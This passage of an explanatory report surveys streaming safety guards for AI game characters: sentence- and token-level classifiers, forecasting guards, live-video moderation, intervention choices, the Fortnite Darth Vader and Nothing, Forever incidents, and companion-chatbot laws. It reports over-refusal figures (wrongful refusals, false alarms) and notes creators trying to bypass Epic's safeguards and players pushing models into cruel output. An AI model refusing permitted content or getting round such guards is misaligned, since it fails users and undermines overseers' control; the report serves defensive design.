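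A single check at the end would also add just 36 milliseconds to the total. However, the user gets the first words after about 0.24 seconds with SentGuard, compared with more than three seconds if the software holds a 160-token reply until the end.

A guard needs training on partial replies to judge them well. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on complete replies. It wrongly flagged about 7 percent of harmless replies when it read them in full, and about 37 percent when it judged them as they were generated. Yu and colleagues therefore built a training set of about 62,000 examples, most of them partial replies. From each harmful reply, they took up to two openings that stopped before the harm began, which they labelled safe, and several longer versions that included the harm, which they labelled unsafe. This teaches the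 guard to recognize where a reply becomes unsafe. On the WildGuardTest benchmark, adding partial replies to the training data raised the share of unsafe replies that SentGuard caught within two sentences from 61 to 89 percent.

Averaged over five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5 percent of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41 percent of safe replies at some point. Both rates varied widely between benchmarks.

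| Benchmark | Caught within one sentence | Caught within two | Caught within six | Safe replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 76.3% | 83.5% | 93.2% | 7.9% |
| Safe-RLHF | 96.4% | 98.3% | 99.7% | 15.2% |
| XSTest | 89.7% | 92.3% | 100% | 4.6% |
| WildGuardTest | 83.5% | 88.7% | 94.4% | 4.5% |
| StreamSafe | 54.6% | 89.8% | 99.8% | About 4.8% |

Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe themselves, and the last figure in its row is derived from the five-benchmark average. Safe-RLHF has the highest detection rates within one and two sentences, but also by far the most false alarms. A safe reply counts as a false alarm if any check flags it, so a long reply has more chances to be wrongly flagged, and a whole session has even more.

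The detection figures count sentences from the start of the reply, not from the point where the harm begins. A reply that turns dangerous in its fifth sentence counts as caught within two sentences only if SentGuard flags it while it is still harmless. Some of the variation between benchmarks may therefore reflect how early their unsafe replies turn unsafe. For Hask, the studio would want to know how many words of a violation get through, which these figures don't measure.

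### A label for every token

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the version of Qwen3Guard for live text, is a separate language model that reads the conversation alongside the generating model. It has two small classifiers attached to its last layer. One classifies the user's message when it is complete. The other gives each new token of the reply one of Qwen3Guard's three labels, and a category if the label isn't Safe. The model reuses its earlier calculations for each new token, so its total computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the reply.

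Training the streaming version of Qwen3Guard required a label for every token, but people seldom agree on the exact word at which a reply becomes unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an automatic method that applies two tests to each position in a harmful reply. In the first, several language models continue the reply from that position, and the full-reply version of Qwen3Guard classifies the results. The position passes if at least 85 percent of the completed replies are Unsafe or Controversial. In the second, a larger model reads only the text up to that position and decides whether it is already unsafe, without guessing what comes next. The first token that passes both tests is the boundary. Earlier tokens are labeled safe, and the boundary and everything after it receive the label of the whole reply.

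Hask's line "I'll find out which school you go to" begins with three harmless words. If Hask has been getting nastier, though, most continuations of "I'll find out" may be violations. The larger model's verdict keeps those three words from being labelled unsafe in the training data.

A guard that checks every token in a 400-token speech has 400 chances to raise a false alarm. Qwen3Guard-Stream therefore flags a reply only when two consecutive tokens are labelled Unsafe or Controversial. If the guard wrongly flagged one token in a thousand at random, stopping at a single flag would interrupt about 33 percent of harmless 400-token speeches (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰), while requiring two in a row would interrupt about 0.04 percent. The actual benefit is smaller because real mistakes tend to cluster: a word that causes one wrong label is still in the text when the guard labels the next token. At 50 tokens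 a second, the rule adds a delay of only 0.02 seconds. It could miss a violation that becomes clear only with the last token, which is another reason to keep the word list for slurs.

In about 86 percent of 813 unsafe replies, the guard's first flag fell inside the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first unsafe one. Replies that included the model's reasoning were harder, and the guard caught 66.8 percent of these within 128 tokens, or about 2.6 seconds of text at 50 tokens a second. According to the Qwen team, judging partial text lowers F1 by about two points on average. The loss was 2.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter version on English replies.

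Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor stops a reply once it has flagged k tokens anywhere in it, instead of requiring two in a row. Raising k increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and reduced recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a small k for children's products and a larger one for customer service. On average, the monitor needed only the first 18 percent of a reply. A running count could be a poor fit for Hask, whose longer speeches might each contain a few doubtful words without breaking a rule.

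*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a second check to reduce false alarms. When a fast guard based on Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a token, a slower check predicts how the reply will continue and reasons about whether it is safe. The system blocks the reply only if both checks classify it as unsafe. This helps with phrases such as "how to overdose", which may be part of advice on preventing an overdose. When GPT-4o wrote replies on sensitive but harmless material, wrongful refusals fell from 28.37 percent with the original small guard to 7.20 percent with *FreoStream*. However, the model keeps generating text during the slower check, so if that check takes a second and the game shows text immediately, the player can receive 50 more tokens. The game could prevent this by holding back text from the flagged token onwards until the check finishes.

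Newer designs also read the generating model's internal activations, as probes do. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) selects which of the model's layers to read based on the text so far.

### Forecasting the rest of the reply

Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels mark the point where a reply has become unsafe. Kavumba and colleagues' StreamGuard, published in April 2026, instead estimates how harmful the reply is likely to be by the time it ends. For a user's message x and the first t tokens of the reply, y_≤t, the value it tries to predict is

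V(x, y_≤t) = E[ O(x, y_≤t + continuation) ]

O is a judge that scores a completed reply from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and E is the average over likely continuations. Nobody can list all the continuations, so Kavumba and colleagues estimated the average from a sample of M of them:

v_t = (1/M) × Σ_m O(x, y_≤t + continuation_m)

They used four language models and had each write four continuations, so M was 16. Qwen3Guard scored the completed replies.

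Suppose Hask has said, "The poison that works best is". If 12 of the 16 continuations name a real poison and score 1, and the other four score 0, the value is 12/16, or 0.75. After "One of these cups is", perhaps one continuation in 16 scores 1, so the value is about 0.06. Neither opening has broken a rule yet, but a guard trained on these values could stop the first before Hask names a poison. The sampling happens only in training. In live use, StreamGuard reads the text and predicts the value directly. The guards that Kavumba and colleagues timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less than the 20 milliseconds between tokens at 50 tokens a second.

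The 813 unsafe replies from the Qwen team were also used to test the timing of interventions. An intervention was on time if it came by the end of the sentence that the annotators had marked.

| Guard (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict reading | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 of the replies and Qwen3Guard-Stream about 64. The two had nearly the same false-positive rate (4.5 and 4.6 percent) on a separate set of harmless replies that resemble unsafe ones, so the improvement didn't come from flagging more of everything. A version of StreamGuard with only 1 billion parameters was on time in 92.9 percent of cases and missed 5.5 percent, but it wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless replies. If the software shows each word immediately, an intervention at the end of the marked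 sentence counts as on time but comes after the user has read the sentence.

How cautious the forecast is depends on how the developers combine the scores. When Kavumba and colleagues trained on the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average, the on-time rate rose to 95.1 percent, and the false-positive rate on the difficult harmless replies rose to 6.8 percent. The on-time rate also depended on which models wrote the continuations. It was 93.8 percent with Llama 3 8B alone and 85.9 percent with Qwen2.5 7B alone.

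This matters for a character like Hask, because "I'll cut" is likely to end differently in a villain's reply than in a helpful assistant's. A studio training a forecasting guard should have the model that plays Hask write the continuations, with Hask's instructions in place, and should score them against Hask's own policy. A general-purpose judge would give a high risk score to most openings of threats that the policy allows.

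### Two results that measure different things

SentGuard's 90.5 percent and StreamGuard's 92.6 percent look like results from the same race, but the tests have little in common.

| | SentGuard | StreamGuard |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | A flag within the first two sentences of the reply | A flag by the end of the first sentence marked as unsafe |
| What counts as a sentence | Any piece that ends in a comma or other listed punctuation | A sentence from the annotated test set |
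| Unsafe replies | From five benchmarks | 813 from one test set |
| False alarms | 7.41% of safe replies from the same five benchmarks | 4.5% of harmless replies from a separate, difficult set |

If a reply turns dangerous in its fifth sentence and the guard stops it there, StreamGuard's test counts the intervention as on time, but SentGuard's 90.5 percent figure excludes it as too late. A guard that flagged every reply at its first word would score 100 percent on both measures. Its false alarms would show up only in the false-positive rates, which come from different material.

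Both teams also tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, and its results show how much the test method matters. It was on time in 89.9 percent of cases in Kavumba and colleagues' test. On Yu and colleagues' five benchmarks, it caught an average of 69.6 percent of unsafe replies within two sentences. SentGuard beat it by 21 points and StreamGuard beat it by 2.7 points, but on different tasks, so these leads don't show that SentGuard is better than StreamGuard. A studio choosing between the two would have to run both on the same lines from its own game, mark where each violation begins, and count the words that get through.

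### Checking words before a voice speaks them

Hask's voice makes the timing easier. The model writes text and a synthetic voice reads it out, so the game can check the words before turning them into sound. Speech also leaves time for the check, because at 150 words a minute a 20-token sentence of about 15 words takes six seconds to say, while the model writes the next one in 0.4 seconds.

If the guard takes 0.1 seconds, the first sentence of the 400-token speech is generated and checked after half a second, and Hask starts talking. The model finishes the speech at eight seconds and the guard finishes checking the complete text at 8.1, when Hask is a few words into the second of twenty sentences. The studio can therefore check the first two sentences individually and hold the other eighteen until the guard has checked the entire speech. The player waits half a second, plus the time the voice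 software needs, and nearly all of the speech gets the more reliable check.

The studio may not need to divide short replies. Oda answers in under thirty words, or about 40 tokens, which the model writes in 0.8 seconds. Checking the complete reply first would take about 0.9 seconds. Recognising the player's speech and synthesising Oda's add to this, so the studio should test how the pause feels in play. The pause would be less noticeable if Oda wiped the counter or looked up before answering.

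These savings depend on having the text first. Some models generate speech directly. Yu and colleagues tested SentGuard only on text, and they point out that harmful content in audio may unfold continuously, without clear sentence boundaries. Guards for such models would need a different way of dividing the stream. A check on text also can't judge tone, so it would pass "What a clever boy" even when the voice makes it cruel.

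An exposure window that is tolerable for an essay can be too long for speech. Half a second is long enough to say a slur, so if the game plays Hask's words before the check has finished, stopping the audio half a second later is too late. The studio should at least run the word list before sending the text to the voice software, since that check takes under a millisecond.

### Live video

Live video has no script to check beforehand. Some generators now make video in short chunks and show each one while they work on the next, so that the viewer can change the scene as it plays. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, measure exposure by counting the harmful frames that the viewer has seen:

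E = h_ν + h_(ν+1) + … + h_(τ−1)

Here ν is the first harmful chunk, τ is the chunk at which the guard stops the stream, and h_t is the number of harmful frames in chunk t. For example, if the harm begins in chunk 3 and the guard withholds chunk 5, the viewer sees chunks 3 and 4. If all 12 frames in each of those chunks are harmful, the viewer sees 24 harmful frames, or 1.5 seconds of video at 16 frames per second.

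Cao and colleagues tested several guards on clips of 81 frames, about five seconds each.

| Check | Harmful frames shown, on average | Frames checked per harmless clip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0 |
| Image classifier on individual frames, 16 a second | 9.36 | 80.3 |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 80.1 |
| Video model on chunks that a cheap score selects | 2.35 | 5.3 |

The image classifier checks about as many frames as the video model but does worse, because some harm depends on the order of events. For example, a hand near a stove and a figure beside a railing both look harmless in a still picture.

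The last row is a cascade, in which a small network reads the generator's internal state before the frames exist and picks the chunks for the video model to examine. It lets through 1.44 more harmful frames per clip than the full check does, but the video model examines only a fifteenth as many frames of harmless video. Choosing the same number of chunks at random left 37.20 harmful frames, so nearly all the benefit comes from the network's choice of chunks. The figures may overstate the video model's performance, because it was also one of the five detectors that Cao and colleagues used to define which chunks were harmful. When 50 people checked those labels, they found that 96.1 percent of the chunks labelled harmful were harmful, but the labels missed about 17 percent of the harmful chunks.

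A filter on the written request did even better in this test and let through no harmful frames, but every unsafe request openly described the unsafe result. In another set, the writers intended an unsafe result but never named it, and the filter blocked only 21.8 percent of the requests. Some innocent requests also led to harmful video, which no filter on requests could have predicted.

Cao and colleagues' system checks suspicious chunks before showing them, so users see prohibited content only when the system misjudges a chunk. Runway, which makes video-generation software, chose to show the video before checking it. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes the system that Runway had designed and tested by September 2026, before releasing more powerful live models. The user's request goes through a fast check. Once the video starts, the software sends frames to a guard model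 while the user watches, and it stops the stream if the guard finds prohibited content.

The guard takes less than 0.5 seconds on average. Its model has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for any one judgement, which makes it about as fast as a much smaller model. In Runway's tests, the check on requests blocked the worst content, but borderline requests sometimes got through and produced glimpses of prohibited material, such as nudity, before the stream stopped. McDowell puts the exposure at less than a second in one place and less than half a second in another. At 24 frames a second, half a second is 12 frames, which is easily enough for a viewer to recognise what is on screen. The slowest checks produce the longest glimpses, and the average check time doesn't show how long those checks take.

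Before the user can download or share the video, Runway checks it again as a whole, because a frame that seems fine alone may be a problem in context. This final check can keep a bad video from spreading, but the person who made it has already watched it.

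## Intervening in a conversation and repairing the guardrail

When Runway's guard finds prohibited content in a live video, the software stops the stream. The software has more options with a game character, and the right one depends on the violation and how much of it the player has already heard.

### Seven responses to one flagged line

Suppose a 13-year-old tells Baron Hask that they hate reading aloud at school. The model drafts, "No wonder your class laughs when you read aloud." Hask's policy forbids insults aimed at the real player, and the guard flags the line before the voice software speaks it. The game could now do any of the following.

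| Response | What the player gets | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Hask says nothing | No safe line is available |
| Replace | A prepared line: "Enough talk. The siege won't wait." | Most violations |
| Regenerate | A second draft: "Then you'll beg for mercy in a whisper." | The model rarely breaks the rule in this situation |
| Steer elsewhere | A new draft, written under an added instruction to leave school alone and talk about the siege | The subject itself keeps producing violations |
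| Offer crisis help | A reviewed message with a helpline, outside the character | The player's own messages suggest self-harm |
| End the session | Hask rides off and the conversation closes | Violations continue after milder responses |
| Send to a person | One of the other responses now, and a moderator reads the exchange later | Unclear cases and new kinds of violation |

A prepared line suits most violations because a writer has already approved it and the game can play it at once. It still has to fit the scene, so the studio needs several lines for each kind of situation. If Hask always mentions the siege, players will work out what triggers the line and may start triggering it for fun. Silence is worse because it looks like a fault, and the player will probably repeat the remark, which gives the model another chance to draft the same insult.

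The more an intervention disrupts the game, the more certainty the guardrail should require before making it. Oda's classifier wrongly flags 2.1 percent of acceptable replies at a threshold of 0.8. If its mistakes are independent, a game that ended the session at the first flag would cut off about 65 percent of harmless 50-reply conversations (1 − 0.979⁵⁰). Waiting for a third flag would cut off about 9 percent, and the player would hear prepared lines in the meantime.

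Talk of self-harm is an exception because Hask's policy accepts false alarms there. Ending the session would also be wrong, since it could leave a distressed child with nobody to talk to. The crisis message should come first and stay on the screen.

### Asking the model to try again

Regenerating keeps the conversation fresh, but it gives the guard another chance to miss something. Let r be the share of drafts that break a rule in the current situation, R the guard's recall, and f its false-positive rate. The guard flags this share of drafts:

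q = r × R + (1 − r) × f

Suppose the software allows up to k drafts and plays a prepared line if the guard rejects them all. If the drafts are independent, the chance that the player hears a violation is

P = r × (1 − R) × (1 + q + q² + … + q^(k−1))

The table uses a recall of 75 percent and a false-positive rate of 2.1 percent.

| Drafts that break a rule | Violation heard, one draft allowed | Violation heard, three drafts allowed |
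|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% | 0.26% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 80% | 20% | 39% |

Extra drafts add almost no risk in an ordinary conversation. But if a player has pushed the model into a state where most drafts are cruel, they nearly double the risk, because the software keeps generating drafts until one gets past the guard. Each new 40-token draft also adds about 0.9 seconds, assuming the speeds used earlier. A sensible limit is one retry, then a prepared line if the guard rejects that draft too. Adding an instruction before the retry should lower r.

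Whichever response the studio chooses, the software should replace the rejected draft in the conversation record with the words the player heard. Otherwise the insult stays in the context and makes similar remarks more likely in the next reply.

### What the software can take back

If the game shows Hask's words as text, it can delete a flagged sentence and show another. A quick reader may have seen the flagged sentence, but can't reread it. With speech, the game can't take back what the player has already heard. At 150 words a minute, the nine-word insult about reading aloud lasts 3.6 seconds. If the game cuts the sound after two seconds, the player has heard "No wonder your class laughs", which is insulting on its own.

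Once the voice has started, the game can only interrupt it and follow with something better, so the studio should choose among the seven responses before the text reaches the voice software. This matters more when players stream or record their games, because a clip can circulate long after the studio fixes the fault.

### How people react to refusals

Some flagged replies answer a player's request, such as "Which real poison works fastest?", put to Hask. The game then has to refuse the request. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of answering such questions. The right-hand column below adapts them to Hask.

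| Strategy | What the reply does | Hask's version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without elaboration | "No." |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | "I'll not name it. Too many have died of it." |
| Redirection | Declines and offers a related, safer subject | "Ask me how I took the castle instead." |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without usable details or an open refusal | "Something bitter in the wine. My cook sees to the rest." |
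| Full compliance | Answers completely | The poison and the dose |

The researchers recruited 480 adults in the United States, who each judged eight replies, for a total of 3,840 evaluations. Before each reply, participants read a question and a motive to adopt for asking it. For example, a request for classic jokes might come from someone compiling a light-hearted book or from someone looking for ways to offend a group. They then saw one of the five kinds of reply, which OpenAI's GPT-4o had written beforehand, and rated it on seven-point scales for helpfulness, frustration and other reactions.

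All four kinds of refusal scored worse than a full answer. Partial compliance lowered the positive ratings the least, by less than half as much as a direct refusal. Explained refusals and redirections fell in between. Ratings depended most on whether the reply matched the participant's expectations, and hardly at all on the participant's assigned motive.

Participants preferred full answers even when playing someone with a harmful motive, so a studio can't judge a guardrail by how much players like its replies. Refusals also annoyed people with harmful motives more than people with harmless ones. Angry complaints about a refusal are therefore weak evidence that the guardrail made a mistake.

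The study supports evasive lines for Hask, who is evasive by nature. It gives weaker support for using them in a tutoring program, because partial compliance hides that something is missing, so a pupil could mistake a vague answer for a complete one. The nine models that Zheng and colleagues examined seldom used this strategy unprompted, and reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked it last. A studio that wants Hask to be vague will have to say so in the character instructions and still check the output, since a partial answer can contain too much.

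Participants judged single, prewritten exchanges, and none of them was a child in the middle of a scene with a villain. The study also concerns things users asked for. The player who talked about school didn't ask for an insult, so the game has no request to refuse and can have Hask say something else.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

Epic Games put a talking Darth Vader into Fortnite on 16 May 2025. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the replies, and ElevenLabs software voiced them in a synthetic version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had died the year before, and Epic had his family's permission.

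Vader had three known safeguards. The first was a set of instructions that prohibited sexual or romantic language, offensive words and talk of terrorism, according to a well-known Fortnite leaker cited in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025). PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) describes the other two, parental controls that could keep a child from talking to Vader and a way for players to report what he said. Only the instructions could make Vader less likely to use an offensive word. Any filters that also ran on his replies let a common expletive through.

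Vader went live at 7 a.m. Eastern time. By 8:30, people on the social network X were sharing a clip of the character swearing. About 40 minutes later, another user posted a clip in which Vader appeared to use a homophobic slur, though GamesRadar+ cautioned that someone might have edited it. At 11:19, Epic announced that it had corrected the problem with a hotfix, a change to a running product outside the normal release schedule. Epic told a reporter that it had made the change "within 30 minutes of this happening in-game".

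The timeline doesn't quite match that figure. A fix within 30 minutes of the first expletive would have been in place by about 9:00, before the second clip appeared. Players may have recorded the second clip earlier, the first fix may not have covered slurs, or Epic may have started counting from a later event. Even so, a same-morning fix is fast and suggests a small change, such as adding an entry to a word list. Gemini wrote the words before the voice software spoke them, so a word list could have blocked that expletive from the start.

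The faster a fault is fixed, the fewer people it reaches. In the earlier example of a trick that spreads by video, Oda's game had 500 extra violations a day. If they came at an even rate, about 10 would get through before a fix made after 30 minutes, and about 59 before a fix made after 2 hours and 49 minutes, the time between 8:30 and Epic's announcement.

The report button may do little to shorten that time, and the same is true of Steam's. The players in the first Vader clip were laughing, and people who enjoy a violation are more likely to share it than to report it. A studio should watch social media on release day and have someone on duty who can add a word or switch a character off.

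### Epic's conversations tool

Epic later gave the people who build Fortnite islands (player-made game worlds) a tool for making similar characters. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026), published on 16 April, introduced the tool for testing only. Creators write a character's personality and choose a voice. Epic adds "safety layers" on top of the model to keep replies within its rules for developers.

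Three new rules apply to the characters themselves. Creators must not make a character designed to give medical or mental health guidance, or one that plays a date, romantic partner or other intimate companion. They must not try to get around Epic's safety systems either, for example by designing a character to bypass the content restrictions. Epic needs this third rule because a creator's instructions go to the same model that Epic is trying to control, so a hostile creator is in a stronger position than a hostile player. Epic can ban the accounts of people who break the rules.

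Creators can also rewrite a character's instructions while the game is running, for example to add the player's score, so a review before release can't cover every version of the instructions. The model's output can also trigger events. In Epic's example, a player who convinces a guard of their worth can make the city gates open. If the guard's reply fails the check, the game should block the reply and cancel the event, which means holding the event until the reply has passed.

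Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) set the date for the tool to leave its experimental phase, and Epic kept to it. Epic gave 36 of its own characters fixed voices and personalities. According to Epic's *Fortnite Ecosystem v41.30*, creators can't edit some of these characters, including Peely and Midas. This protects Epic's best-known characters from hostile instructions, but players can still say anything to them.

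In its current FAQ, Epic Games describes the live protection as safety layers and filters on top of the model. If a player expresses thoughts of self-harm, for example, the character directs them to professional help. Hask's policy is more cautious because it replaces the character's reply with a reviewed message.

Parents can allow or refuse conversations with AI features across Epic's products. If a child has a Cabined Account, Epic's restricted account for younger players, a parent must finish setting it up before giving permission. Players can report a character through the game's menu, which sends Epic a text log of the exchange to improve the safeguards. Epic does not otherwise store transcripts or the player's voice. This is good for privacy, but Epic can't search old conversations for violations that nobody reported.

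In April the characters ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The FAQ now refers to "self hosted" models, so Epic has changed the model within months.

### When the filter isn't running

*Nothing, Forever*, an AI-written parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, began streaming around the clock on Twitch in December 2022. Twitch suspended the show for two weeks in February 2023 after a change of model led to its main character making transphobic remarks in a stand-up routine.

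Mismatch Media, which made the show, first blamed a switch of models, in a statement preserved by the AI Incident Database. OpenAI's Davinci model had failed during an outage, so the company moved the show to Curie, an older and less capable model. It said OpenAI's moderation tools had worked with Davinci but not with Curie. In a later statement, quoted in Mediaite's *AI-Generated Seinfeld Banned From Twitch After Character Gets Transphobic*, the company said it had "mistakenly believed" it was using OpenAI's moderation system.

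If the later statement is right, the switch probably exposed an existing gap. Davinci had seldom produced anything a filter would need to stop, so the makers had no reason to notice that none was running.

Peters reported in *The AI-powered Seinfeld spoof is set to return to Twitch* that, before *Nothing, Forever* returned, Mismatch connected OpenAI's moderation tool and tested it for missed violations. Mismatch was also working on a second check, in which a language model would answer questions about each piece of text. Co-founder Skyler Hartle would not guarantee that the new system would work every time. Gizmodo's *AI Seinfeld Show ‘Nothing, Forever’ Gets Un-Cancelled* announced the show's return, and it came back in March.

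The case suggests some checks for a studio to run after every change to a model or to its instructions:

1. Send a planted violation through the finished game. Put a nonsense phrase on the word list, make the test character say it, and confirm that the player hears a prepared line. Then do the same with real violations of each rule, since the word list could be working while another detector is off.
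2. Test every fallback model with the same guard and the same character instructions. If no fallback has passed, the game should switch to prepared lines during an outage.
3. Disconnect the guard on purpose. The game should then play prepared lines and hold back anything the guard hasn't checked.
4. Replay saved conversations several times each, including every past incident.
5. Compare the share of replies that the guard flags before and after the change.
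6. Keep the previous version ready, so that the studio can restore it in minutes.

The fifth check can also run all the time, and it quickly reveals a filter that has stopped working. The 3/n rule also works in reverse. If the guard normally flags a share q of replies, it has only about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the next 3/q. Oda's classifier flagged 50 of 1,000 replies at a threshold of 0.8, so q is 0.05, and 60 replies in a row without a flag should raise an alarm. A sudden rise in flags also needs attention, because the new model may be breaking more rules or the guard may be misreading its style.

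The same applies to small edits to the instructions. Telling the model to make Hask "more frightening" could raise the share of drafts that break a rule, and the guard would then miss more violations even if its recall stayed the same.

### Duties to act during a conversation

Some interventions are legal requirements. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots" (AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations). An operator may not offer one without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Under the protocol, the operator must show users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm a notice that refers them to a crisis service. The duty applies to users of every age. The operator must also publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report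 each year how many referrals it made.

SB 243 also requires operators to tell users they know are minors that they are talking to AI, and to remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A timer is enough to trigger the reminder, but the other duties that apply during a conversation depend on software that recognises what someone has said.

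The statute exempts a video game character if its replies are limited to the game and it "cannot discuss" mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation about subjects unrelated to the game. Oda with 200 recorded lines would easily meet this test. A free-talking Hask might not, because an instruction or an imperfect filter can't make it impossible to discuss a subject. The law may not cover Hask anyway if the character can't sustain a relationship with the player. A studio that is unsure can still run the crisis check.

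A similar New York law took effect earlier, on 5 November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Under New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), an AI companion must have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and for referring the user to crisis services. The disclosure rule, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Notifications* (2026), requires a notice telling users that they aren't talking to a human. They must receive it at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and every three hours if the conversation continues.

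Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require crisis detection and referral. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a further step for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law requires "additional intervention" if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, so a single prepared message would not satisfy it, and the guard has to track whether it has already sent that message.

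California has since gone further with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. An operator that lets children use its chatbot must refer those at risk to crisis services. When the operator determines that a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, it must notify a linked parent, if doing so doesn't endanger the child, or give the child a direct way to reach a helpline. It must also take reasonable measures against fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour, including simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks and claiming to be human. Children's sessions are limited to an hour by default.

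The law also covers chatbot design. Operators must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot. They must also keep its memory of past conversations off by default. An update counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance, so replacing the model could require a new assessment.

Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most of the new duties starting on 1 July. The law also deletes SB 243's rules for known minors. On a plain reading, those rules end six months before their replacements begin, but the crisis referral duty continues throughout.

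New York's newer law is much stricter about characters like Hask. Governor Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, as ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars operators from providing minors with twelve kinds of feature, including output suggesting that the AI is "a real or fictional individual or character that is human". Oda and Hask are both fictional humans. The bill exempts customer service, technical assistance and internal business tools, but not games.

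California generally requires "reasonable measures", which a good but imperfect filter might satisfy. New York's text prohibits the listed outputs outright, and a filter enforcing this prohibition would have to block nearly everything Hask says. Unless regulators or courts read the law more narrowly, the studio would have to determine players' ages and give minors in New York a scripted Hask. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which could complicate enforcement.

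China also regulates AI that imitates human personalities, under rules that took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour or trigger extreme emotional responses. Services must also file a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

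| Law | Act during the conversation | Disclose | Design and document |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Refer users at risk to crisis services; limit sexual content for known minors | Say that it is AI if users could be misled; remind known minors every three hours | Maintain and publish a crisis protocol |
| New York, 2025 | Detect signs of self-harm and refer the user | Say that it is not human at the start and every three hours | Build the protocol into the product |
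| California SB 1119 | Refer children at risk; notify a parent or connect a helpline in an emergency; prevent fourteen behaviours | Repeat age-appropriate notices that it is AI | Assess risks before release; set limits on time and memory |
| New York, 2026 | Generate none of the listed outputs for minors | – | Establish users' ages |
| China, 2026 | Keep harmful content from minors | – | Assess safety before launch and as the service grows |

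Neither California statute sets a minimum recall for the crisis check or a deadline in seconds. SB 1119 calls for "timely" support and for notice to parents "as soon as practicable". A studio therefore has to choose its own threshold and be ready to defend it, because both statutes allow people who are harmed to sue.

SB 1119 also requires an operator to keep the relevant records for at least three years if it notifies a parent of an imminent threat, or learns that a child has seriously self-harmed or died because of the conversations. A studio that normally deletes its transcripts would need a way to save those conversations first.

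## Measuring misses and false alarms

A studio that must defend its threshold needs to know how many violations its guard misses and how many acceptable replies it blocks. A benchmark score is a poor guide to either number, because benchmarks contain far more violations than ordinary conversations.

### A good score and a precision of 1.3 percent

Suppose the models behind Oda and Hask write one million replies a week, 1,000 of them break the rules, and the guard catches 95 percent of those 1,000. The table shows the resulting numbers for two published false-alarm rates. The first, 7.41 percent, is the share of safe replies that Yu and colleagues' SentGuard flagged at any point while checking them piece by piece. The second, 0.05 percent, is the share of queries that Anthropic's probe and classifier refused in real traffic.

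| | False-positive rate 7.41% | False-positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 950 | 950 |
| Violations missed | 50 | 50 |
| False alarms | about 74,000 | about 500 |
| Precision | 1.3% | 66% |
| Chance of a false alarm in 40 acceptable replies | 95% | 2% |

In the first column, only one flag in 79 is right. The general formula is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of replies that break the rules, R is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. The share π is called the base rate, and it matters as much as the quality of the guard. On a benchmark in which half the replies are violations, the guard in the first column would have a precision of 93 percent and an F1 of 0.94, which would look excellent in a published comparison. The guard is no worse in the game, but the game gives it 999 acceptable replies for every violation.

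For half of the flags to be right, f must be about as small as πR, which is just under one in a thousand here. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives similar examples for a defence that stops 90 percent of attacks. If 1 percent of interactions are attacks, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent gives a precision of about 47 percent. If 0.1 percent are attacks, the false-alarm rate must be 0.1 percent for the same precision. Since developers rarely know the base rate exactly, the paper recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible values.

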